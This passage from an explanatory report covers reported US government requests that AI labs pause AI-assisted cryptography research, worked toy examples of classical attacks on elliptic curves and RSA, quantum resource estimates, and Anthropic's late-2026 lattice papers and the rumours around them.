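On the other side, VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. NIST would depend on the NSA for much of the analysis whichever agency spoke for the government, and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair damaged NIST's reputation too. But the agency that does the analysis doesn't have to be the one that presents it. NIST could publish the assessment, say which parts came from the NSA and let briefed academics from several countries comment on it. That would answer most of Soghoian's complaint without revealing the method.

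### The pause in AI cryptography research

The US government has also tried to limit new discoveries. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that might break encryption. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin 2026) sets out the sequence of reports.

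Two reports followed on December 6. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, in private conversations that began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. Reuters then published the fullest account, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had effectively stopped in November.

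Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had drafted and shared with the companies. Some measures were in force by December 8 and others were only proposals:

| Measure | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI-powered cryptography research | Reportedly in effect at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The NSA asked for it |
| Secrecy about methods and dates | In effect at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies consult the government on disclosure |
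| Limits on what users can do with commercial models | Anthropic and OpenAI are adding their own | The NSA is considering steps to stop users finding weaknesses in algorithms |
| US security clearances | Proposed | For people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work |
| A "first look" for the NSA | Proposed | For any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking |

Soghoian writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the research. Reuters describes only a request, and VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory complied. Anthropic released its lattice papers on November 30, so the pause can't have stopped all publication, though Anthropic may have finished that work before October.

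### The NSA's authority to restrict research

No report identifies a law that would let the NSA order the pause. Reuters could not determine whether the draft rules would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of American technology and cryptography. Private-company employees who do sensitive government work often hold security clearances, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

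A binding rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up. It would probably be challenged in court. In 1995 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the rule an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules soon afterwards, and the courts never settled the question.

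A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to agree when the NSA asks it to pause something else, even if no law requires it to. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but ends the article by praising it as proactive.

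### What the companies and the NSA answered

Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI pointed to the previous day's joint statement. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

The joint statement, by contrast, doesn't mention a pause. It describes testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as best practice, because systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them and early discovery gives defenders time. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI can consistently believe that the government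 should make the decision and that a long pause would be wrong, but the companies would have had little reason to quote Goldwasser if they were happy with the pause.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA, presented the episode as a success. In a statement that VandeHei quotes, he called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

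The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, 2026). The agency said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign intelligence services. Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026) quotes a longer passage in which the agency says those services are targeting the companies' "models, research, and people".

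The statement does not deny the pause. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could delay research in one small field and still maintain that it was not slowing technology in general.

### Whether a pause makes anyone safer

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reports, and the laboratories are responsible for their own security. Spies couldn't steal methods that the laboratories hadn't developed because of a pause. A pause could also help without stopping foreign research permanently. If it delays a practical attack by even a year, more hospitals and banks will have moved to PQC when the attack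 arrives.

Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts believe controls would harm national security.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had taken nearly two months from Anthropic's work, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. It is too pessimistic to conclude from these figures that the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead, because American models keep improving in other ways during a pause and a Chinese laboratory would still have to find the attack. But the same figures would make a year-long pause hard to defend.

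Clearances would also divide the research teams. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or limit the work to staff who could get a clearance. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Some of them could move to a laboratory in another country, which is the opposite of what the NSA wants.

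A broad pause would also weaken the defence. The agencies want the whole internet to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the strongest AI models are now among the best tools for checking whether those algorithms are secure. If the pause covers post-quantum algorithms, American laboratories have stopped testing the replacements just as everyone is being told to install them. It would make more sense to tightly control attacks on the old algorithms but allow open research on the new ones, because a flaw in ML-KEM would be much easier to deal with in 2027 than after banks, browsers and satellites depend on it.

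## What it costs to break elliptic curves and RSA

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how much security any algorithm has lost, so outsiders can only calculate how much computation the already public attacks need. Those attacks take about 2^128 steps to break a 256-bit curve and about 2^112 to break 2,048-bit RSA, far more than anyone can carry out. These figures show how much a new discovery would have to reduce the work before anyone could use it.

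### Pollard's rho on a small curve

The toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 17, has 19 points, including an extra point that acts as zero. Repeatedly adding the starting point G = (5, 1) to itself reaches all of them, and 19 copies of G add up to zero. Suppose someone's public key is Q = (0, 11). The private key is the number d for which d copies of G add up to Q. Finding d from G and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

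An attacker could try every d in turn. John Pollard's rho method, from 1978, is much faster. It wanders from point to point by adding copies of G and Q, and waits for the path to cross itself:

1. The attacker starts at G and picks a fixed rule for moving on. Here the rule is to add Q if the point's first coordinate is odd and G if it is even.
2. The path runs (5, 1), (16, 4), (9, 1), (0, 6), (13, 7) and then (5, 1) again.
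3. Those five steps added Q three times and G twice, yet ended where they began. So 2G + 3Q must be zero, which means that 2 + 3d is a multiple of 19.
4. The only d from 1 to 18 that fits is 12, since 2 + 36 = 38. Twelve copies of (5, 1) do make (0, 11).

Each point depends only on the one before it, so a path that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop forever. The loop usually starts partway along the path, so a drawing of the path looks like the Greek letter ρ.

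The method is fast because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items, which is also why two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) gives the expected number of steps as √(πn/2) for a group of n points, or about 5.5 for the toy curve. Attackers can reduce this by a further factor of 1.4 by treating each point and its mirror image as one.

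The work also splits well across many machines. Each machine follows its own path and reports only rare points, such as those whose first coordinate starts with a long run of zeros, and a central server looks for matches. A thousand machines are nearly a thousand times as fast as one, and they need little memory.

*How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, from cryptography.consulting, lists the work of breaking a curve as 2^128 steps for P-256 and secp256k1, 2^126 for Ed25519 and 2^192 for P-384. Ed25519's figure is slightly lower than P-256's because its group has only about 2^252 points.

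### The largest curves solved so far

The largest elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem that anyone has publicly solved in full had a group of about 2^117 points. *Faster elliptic-curve discrete logarithms on FPGAs* (Bernstein, Engels and colleagues, 2016) describes the attack, which ran for about six months on 64 to 576 reprogrammable chips and finished in December 2016. The curve was over a binary field, where coordinates are strings of bits instead of numbers modulo a prime, and this suits such chips.

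The record for prime-field curves, the kind that browsers use, is slightly lower. A team with more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles broke a 112-bit curve in 2009, and a Japanese group reached 114 bits in 2017 on a curve with extra symmetry. The 131-bit challenges that the company Certicom set in the 1990s were still unsolved in 2026.

Hobbyists have done more total work than any of these teams. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues report that by 2025 hobbyists had recovered secp256k1 keys known to lie in a range of 2^129 values. Recovering such a key takes roughly 2^65 steps. This doesn't endanger ordinary keys, which can lie anywhere among 2^256 values.

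Every two bits added to the group size double the work, so breaking P-256 would take about 7 × 10^20 times as many steps as the 2016 record, an increase that faster chips alone will not offset.

### Why the shortcut for ordinary numbers fails on curves

Diffie-Hellman with ordinary numbers needs much longer keys because of a method called index calculus. It can recover the secret exponent in the earlier toy exchange, where 2^x leaves remainder 7 modulo 101, without stepping through the powers of 2 until 7 appears:

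1. The attacker raises 2 to various powers and keeps the results that split entirely into small primes. For instance, 2^7 leaves 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, and 2^26 leaves 20 = 2 × 2 × 5.
2. Each result gives an equation for the exponents that produce those primes. The powers of 2 repeat every 100 steps, so the exponent for 3 is 69 (three times 69 is 207, which counts as 7). The exponent for 5 is 26 − 2 = 24.
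3. The attacker now multiplies the target by powers of 2 until the result also splits. 7 × 2^8 leaves 75 = 3 × 5 × 5, whose exponent is 69 + 24 + 24 = 117, which counts as 17.
4. Subtracting the 8 gives x = 9.

With a large prime, step 2 becomes a huge system of linear equations, which computers solve well. *Factoring and Discrete Logarithms in Subexponential Time* (Galbraith, 2012) presents this reduction to linear algebra as the natural way to attack factoring too.

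Points on a curve can be added but don't split into small primes. In place of primes, an attacker can choose a set of points with small coordinates, then try to write other points as sums of a few of them. This requires solving a system of polynomial equations, which on ordinary prime-field curves has taken more work than it saved. *New algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves* (2015) notes that the first attempts brought no improvement on prime-field curves, and proposes a faster method only for binary curves.

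According to the same paper, the problem is easy on supersingular and anomalous curves, two types that designers check for and avoid. Diem (2010), in *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves*, proved that certain curves over extension fields, where each coordinate has several components, also allow faster attacks. P-256, Curve25519 and secp256k1 are not among these weak curves.

The security of elliptic curves depends on attackers finding no structure they can exploit, because such structure can greatly reduce the work of an attack. *Computation of a 30750-Bit Binary Field Discrete Logarithm* (Granger and Kleinjung, 2020) reports solving a 30,750-bit problem in a binary field with about 2,900 years of work on a single processor core. A 795-bit problem in a prime field had taken about 3,100 such years. Researchers are still looking for similar structure in elliptic curves. In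 July, *A Guess and Determine Attack on the Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem* (Mahalanobis, 2026) presented an attack that works on any curve, though Mahalanobis said it poses no security risk for now.

### What the square-root limit rules out

Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that an algorithm needs about √n steps if it only adds and compares points, without using their coordinates. Mathematicians call such an algorithm generic. Pollard's rho is generic and takes about √n steps, so no generic method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

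Because of this limit, the rumoured attack on 256-bit curves, if it exists and runs on ordinary computers, would probably have to use the coordinates, the curve's equation or the prime behind it, rather than just a cleverer random walk. Index calculus gets below the same limit in the same way, by factoring the numbers instead of treating them as labels.

The limit also counts all the work, including any done in advance. A generic attacker who first spends about 2^171 steps building a table for one 256-bit curve could then break each key on it in about 2^85 steps. Building that table is infeasible, but the example shows why a low number of steps per key means little unless the preparatory work is counted too. Shoup's proof doesn't cover quantum computers either, because although Shor's algorithm also only adds points, it does so in superposition.

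### The new algorithms of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic puzzle takes to solve. Researchers soon used the result to attack elliptic curves. A team in Bochum, Germany, published a classical algorithm that is subexponential on prime-field curves, meaning its exponent grows more slowly than the key length, unlike that of Pollard's rho. The expected time for a b-bit field is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz.

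The O hides a constant that nobody has published for P-256. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the attack would take about 2^152 steps on a 256-bit curve, more than Pollard's rho takes. It would be faster than rho only on curves of more than 65,536 bits. The real constant could be smaller or larger, but the formula alone gives no reason to worry about P-256.

Satoru Kanno, technology chief of the Japanese company GMO Connect, checked a related algorithm from Zhejiang University more carefully. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, whose title asks whether elliptic-curve signatures have really been broken, he applied the algorithm's steps to P-256. One search step alone took far more work than Pollard's rho, so he left the estimate of P-256's security at about 128 bits. He did not rule out a faster way of doing that step.

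kjfriedo suggests that these results may explain the NSA's preference for larger curves. They do make a practical shortcut easier to imagine, but someone would still have to find a much faster version.

### Factoring and the number field sieve

The best public attack on a large RSA modulus is the number field sieve. It looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder. The modulus 1,649 shows the idea:

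1. The attacker looks for squares whose remainders split into small primes. 41² leaves 32, which is 2^5, and 43² leaves 200, which is 2³ × 5².
2. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, because every prime now appears an even number of times: 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². In a real attack, linear algebra picks out the combination from many millions of candidates.
3. On the other side, 41 × 43 leaves 114. So 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194.
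4. 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 194 shares the factor 97. These are the two primes.

The number field sieve improves step 1 by working in two number systems at once, which keeps the numbers smaller and so more likely to factor into small primes. "Sieve" refers to how it finds multiples of each small prime in bulk.

RSA gains security slowly as keys grow because the best known classical factoring algorithm runs in subexponential time. Increasing the key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits raises the security level only from about 112 bits to 128, and matching P-384's 192-bit level would take a modulus of about 7,680 bits.

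In 2019 an international team factored a 795-bit number and solved a discrete logarithm of the same size, using about 35 million hours of computation in total, according to UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*. Better algorithms meant the work took much less computation than earlier records had suggested. The factoring record rose to 829 bits in February 2020. A 2,048-bit modulus would take roughly 600 billion times as much work as the 795-bit one, according to the sieve's running-time formula.

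### A hypothetical cube-root attack

Suppose a new attack needed only as many steps as the cube root of the group size, instead of the square root. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation about such an attack, with no change for RSA. The table shows the effect on the imaginary machine described earlier, which takes 10^18 steps a second, equivalent to a billion chips each taking a billion steps a second.

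| Curve | Attack | Steps | Time on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit | Pollard's rho | 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 384-bit | Pollard's rho | 2^192 | 2 × 10^32 years |
| 256-bit | Hypothetical cube root | 2^85 | About 15 months |
| 384-bit | Hypothetical cube root | 2^128 | 11 trillion years |

Cook estimates that the energy for 2^85 steps would cost around $100 million, with rough calculations ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. The whole project would probably cost more, because this estimate leaves out the machines. In 2016, Bernstein and colleagues estimated that 5 million reprogrammable chips could break one 163-bit curve in a year for under $2 billion. That curve has a symmetry that reduces the attack to about 2^77 steps. An attack of 2^85 steps is more than 200 times as large and would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars on the same hardware. Custom chips would be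 far more efficient, but someone would have to design them and make them in enormous numbers.

Under this hypothesis, a rich state might break a few keys it cared about very much, but a criminal gang could break none. Later keys might take less work. With Pollard's rho, the points collected for one key help with the next, so breaking 25 keys takes only about five times as much work as breaking one. A new method might not have this advantage, and it might need an impossible amount of memory.

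The 384-bit curve, P-384, would still be safe from this attack. At Cook's middle price, the energy for the 2^128 steps needed to break it would cost several million times the world's annual economic output. P-384 would have the security that P-256 was supposed to have, which is about the same as that of 3,072-bit RSA. Much software already supports P-384, so it is a practical stopgap for systems that can't yet run PQC.

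If a further improvement reduced the work to the fourth root of the group order, P-384's security would fall to 96 bits, and breaking it would take about 2,500 years on the imaginary machine.

The cube-root figures fit the NSA's advice but don't confirm the rumour, because anyone could have worked backwards from that advice to a cube root. With those figures, P-256 would be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA, and P-384 would have exactly 128 bits of security.

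Certicom's open challenges offer a better test. A 131-bit curve takes about 2^65 steps with Pollard's rho but would take only about 2^44 with a cube-root attack. A single chip running a billion steps a second would finish the cube-root attack in about four hours, so anyone who had one could solve the challenge quickly unless each step took far more computation than a step of rho. A sudden run of solutions would be strong evidence of a new method.

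### What a quantum attack would need

256-bit elliptic curves are easier for quantum computers to break than 2,048-bit RSA, because Shor's algorithm works on much shorter numbers. The reverse is true for classical computers. Moving to P-384 would make the quantum attack take only about 3.4 times as long.

In their estimates, researchers distinguish between two kinds of qubit, the quantum version of a bit. Physical qubits are the devices themselves, which make frequent errors. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits, often hundreds, that corrects those errors. Researchers measure the length of a calculation in Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that take substantial resources to perform reliably.

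In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney cut the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) proposed linking several smaller processors. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) shortened the calculation further.

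The main estimate for elliptic curves comes from Google. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) found that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would break secp256k1. They withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits exist without seeing them. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a shorter calculation from the company Initio Intelligence. All versions of that calculation use fewer than 30 million Toffoli gates, but they need 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits.

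| Target | Source | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| RSA-2048 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |
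| RSA-2048 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 51,703 cat qubits | 13.5 hours |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 256-bit curve | Dallaire-Demers and colleagues | 38,581 cat qubits | Hours to about a day |

Cat qubits suppress one of the two main types of error in the hardware itself, so each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits. Nobody has built them in numbers close to these. The lowest estimate that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues discuss is for neutral atoms held in place by lasers. It requires fewer than 10,000 atoms to break a 256-bit curve and about 13,000 to break RSA-2048, with runs lasting days.

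Existing machines are much smaller. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a survey from June, lists IBM's Condor with 1,121 physical qubits and an array from Atom Computing with 1,180. It also lists 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's Helios and up to 96 in a system built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Google's attack needs at least 1,200 logical qubits that stay reliable for tens of millions of operations.

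Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect a machine that can break a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033 if hardware meets their assumptions. The early end looks very optimistic. Even their smallest design needs more than 30 times as many physical qubits as Condor has, and those qubits are of a less developed type. When they wrote, nobody had run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on even a tiny prime-field curve, so doing it on their 6-bit test curve, which is small enough to solve by hand, would be a milestone.

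Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption have fallen much faster than the number of qubits in laboratory machines has risen. The estimate for RSA-2048 on comparable hardware fell about twentyfold between 2019 and 2025. That drop did not depend on better hardware, so tracking the number of qubits in existing machines gives only partial warning of an attack.

Who is at risk from the first quantum computers that can break these keys will depend on how fast they run. A machine that took three days per key could break about 120 keys a year, enough to read selected recordings of an embassy's encrypted traffic but not to decrypt internet traffic in bulk. A machine that took ten minutes per key could break more than 50,000 a year.

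## Whether the replacement algorithms are safe

Nobody has published an attack that comes close to breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA. But on November 30, two days before the US agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for the kind of mathematical problem that both depend on. The company said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Other results released the same day made a slower family of algorithms look safer. The difference is that the slower family lacks the regular pattern that ML-KEM's designers built into its equations to save space and time.

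### Learning with errors

Both standards are based on the learning-with-errors problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The problem is to recover secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong.

In a toy version there are two secret numbers, x and y, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The key's owner picks x = 4 and y = 7 and publishes three equations:

- 5x + 9y ≈ 15
- 8x + 3y ≈ 6
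- 2x + 11y ≈ 16

The exact results would be 14, 7 and 16. The owner added an error of 1 to the first and −1 to the second, and left the third unchanged.

Without the errors, school algebra would solve these equations. Multiplying the second equation by 3 gives x + 9y on the left, because 24 counts as 1, and subtracting that from the first equation leaves 4x. With the published numbers, 4x comes to 15 − 18 = −3, which counts as 20. That makes x appear to be 5 and y appear to be 4. Both are wrong, because multiplying the second equation by 3 also tripled its error. The mistake shows up in the third equation, where 2 × 5 + 11 × 4 leaves 8, far from 16.

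An attacker who knows that each error is −1, 0 or 1 can try all nine combinations for the first two equations. Only the correct combination gives an answer that also fits the third equation. ML-KEM-768 has 768 secret numbers, and each error can take five values, so there are about 10^537 combinations. Real attacks are much faster than guessing, but they still take exponential time.

The owner can still read messages despite the errors. To send a bit, someone adds up some of the published equations, say the first and third, which gives 7x + 20y ≈ 8. To send a 0 they leave the 8 alone, and to send a 1 they add 11, about half of 23, to make 19. The owner knows x and y, so can work out that 7x + 20y is really 7. If the owner receives 19, subtracting 7 leaves 12, which is close to half of 23, so the bit is a 1. If the owner receives 8, subtracting 7 leaves 1, which is close to zero, so the bit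 is a 0. An eavesdropper who doesn't know x and y can't tell the two messages apart.

The problem belongs to lattice cryptography because the exact results for all possible secrets form a lattice, a regular grid of points. The published results are a point slightly off the grid, and finding the secret means finding the grid point nearest to it. This is easy in two dimensions and very hard in hundreds. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) notes the rare assurance that anyone who could solve random examples of the problem could also solve the hardest cases of certain older lattice problems. This rules out a scheme that is weak only because its keys happen to be easy cases, but it doesn't prove that the hardest cases are hard.

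### What structure adds

An unstructured version of the problem with 768 equations in 768 unknowns needs a table of 589,824 random coefficients. ML-KEM fills its table by a rule instead. In a toy table with four columns, the first row might be 3, 5, 2, 7. The next row shifts everything one place to the right and brings the last number round to the front with its sign reversed:

- 3, 5, 2, 7
- −7, 3, 5, 2
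- −2, −7, 3, 5
- −5, −2, −7, 3

Four numbers now determine all sixteen. The rule is the same as multiplying polynomials while treating X⁴ as −1, which computers can do very quickly.

Each block in ML-KEM is 256 numbers wide, and 256 numbers determine all 65,536 of its entries. ML-KEM-768 arranges nine blocks in a three-by-three square, so the whole table needs 2,304 random numbers. The degree, n, is the width of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side. *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (2026) gives n as 256 in every version of ML-KEM and k as 2, 3 or 4. The versions are named ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 after the product of n and k.

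Cryptographers call this version of the problem Module-LWE. Its keys are about ten times smaller than those of the unstructured version. Much of the reduction occurs because one multiplication of blocks produces 256 noisy results, enough to carry a 256-bit secret. An unstructured scheme has to publish several sets of equations to carry as much.

ML-DSA uses blocks of the same width but a much larger modulus, 8,380,417 (*Beyond LWE*, 2026). ML-DSA's security also depends on a second problem, Module-SIS, which involves finding small numbers, not all zero, that make a set of such equations come out to zero.

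A table built by a rule contains a pattern that an attacker may find a use for. For years that risk stayed mostly theoretical, because the most practical attacks don't use the pattern and work the same way on a structured lattice as on any other, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

### Anthropic's four papers

The main paper that Anthropic released on November 30 is about module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Module lattices of small rank are lattices made of a few blocks, and a power-of-two cyclotomic ring is the shift-and-reverse pattern for blocks whose width is a power of two. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use lattices of this kind.

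The paper presents a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. For extremely wide blocks, a structured lattice is easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this with unreleased Claude models, and that Nadim Kobeissi, who read the work before publication, wrote that it "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude". Three independent researchers confirmed the attack in theory for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and one said it came as a surprise.

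Lattices don't contain the simple kind of repeating cycle that Shor's algorithm needs. The nearest substitute is the dihedral coset problem, in which the hidden pattern involves the rotations and reflections of a polygon. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes earlier progress toward solving it. In 2025 one group found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a related problem, but it needed far more data than a lattice scheme reveals. In 2026 Wen and Zheng linked another related problem to Module-LWE with the same kind of blocks that ML-KEM uses. In August 2026 Simon claimed a quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem fast enough to undermine ML-KEM's central assumption, but the claim failed.

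Claude had already exploited lattice structure in the July attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. That attack didn't carry over to ML-KEM, because ML-KEM's designers deliberately avoided the extra structure in HAWK's lattice. The November attack applies to structure that ML-KEM has.

Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative. Anthropic also reported that its models did not improve on non-quantum attacks against mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured, or on quantum attacks against the unstructured ones. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers,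 counts all this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices.

A failed search for attacks is better evidence that an algorithm is safe if the searchers tried hard. The group therefore asked AI laboratories to report what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. If a strong model finds nothing after a week of computing, that is weak evidence of safety. Several months without a successful attack would be much better evidence, though a stronger model might still succeed next year.

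### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Word spread among researchers after a mid-November lattice workshop at MIT, according to Inquisitr. By the last weekend of November, public rumours had gone well beyond the papers' findings.

On Saturday, November 28, the Guardian reported rumours that AI laboratories had made significant discoveries in cryptography. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase denied knowing of any practical threat, including a supposed fast method for factoring large numbers, which would have broken RSA. The review group's website appeared that weekend. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, notes that Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic. Weis then explained that the group was independent of the company and that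 his post announcing it was not a hint.

The main paper's title leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of it. The hash concealed the title but would let him prove later that he had known it. Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. Michael DeBono had two AI models, Gemini and Fable, produce plausible titles until one matched, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told*.

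Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had told his blog readers that the result was real and put no deployed system in immediate danger. People still accused him of spreading rumours. He couldn't see why Anthropic didn't publish once the rumours had started, since nothing in the paper was dangerous.

That complaint is fair about the final weekend, when each extra day of silence mainly helped the story about RSA spread. The two weeks before it were useful because outside reviewers had time to estimate the resources the attack would need. Their estimate came out with the paper, so reporters could give a figure when they called the attack "theoretical".

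### What the attack would cost

An exponential attack gets out of hand quickly as a problem grows. A quasi-polynomial attack, such as one that takes n^(log n) steps, grows far more slowly. With logarithms in base 2, the two compare like this:

| Block width n | Exponential, 2^n | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^256 |

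The first row may look more alarming than it should, because its formula leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. ML-KEM has n = 256, and the logarithm of 256 is 8, so the formula as written gives 256^8, or 2^64, which is within reach of a large computing project. If the missing multiplier is 16, the exponent rises from 8 to 128 and the result is 256^128, or 2^1024.

CIRG gives a running time of n^(poly(k) log n), where k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. When k is fixed, poly(k) is a constant, so theorists can call the attack quasi-polynomial, but in practice the running time depends heavily on that constant. After using AI models to improve the attack, the group estimated that breaking the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker.

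The new attack would take about 2^1000 operations, or 10^301, which is far more than any computer could perform. If every atom in the observable universe had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 10^116. ML-KEM-512 only has to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so the new attack is vastly slower than the old ones. By contrast, breaking Bitcoin's curve with Shor's algorithm would take about 90 million of a quantum computer's most demanding operations, or roughly 2^26.

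The way the standards scale also works against this attack. Its advantage grows with n, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises k and leaves n at 256. If poly(k) were k^4, for illustration, the multiplier would be 16 for ML-KEM-512, 81 for ML-KEM-768 and 256 for ML-KEM-1024. The work required would rise from 2^1,024 to 2^5,184 to 2^16,384.

NIST also has a third lattice standard, FN-DSA, in draft. *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) lists two versions, FN-DSA-512 and FN-DSA-1024, numbered by their block width, n. Unlike ML-KEM and ML-DSA, FN-DSA reaches its higher security level by doubling n, which makes Anthropic's result more concerning for it than for the other two. Neither version is close to being broken, and Ryan considers both degrees much too small for the attack. But the review group's estimate of the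 work the attack would take covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and a similar estimate for FN-DSA would be useful before NIST finishes the standard.

### Whether to trust structured lattices less

Anthropic said that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". Some coverage still made the result sound like a break, including a Guardian headline that said Anthropic said it had "cracked" a form of advanced encryption. Inquisitr quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, as telling NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". His MIT colleague Yael Tauman Kalai also said it won't threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

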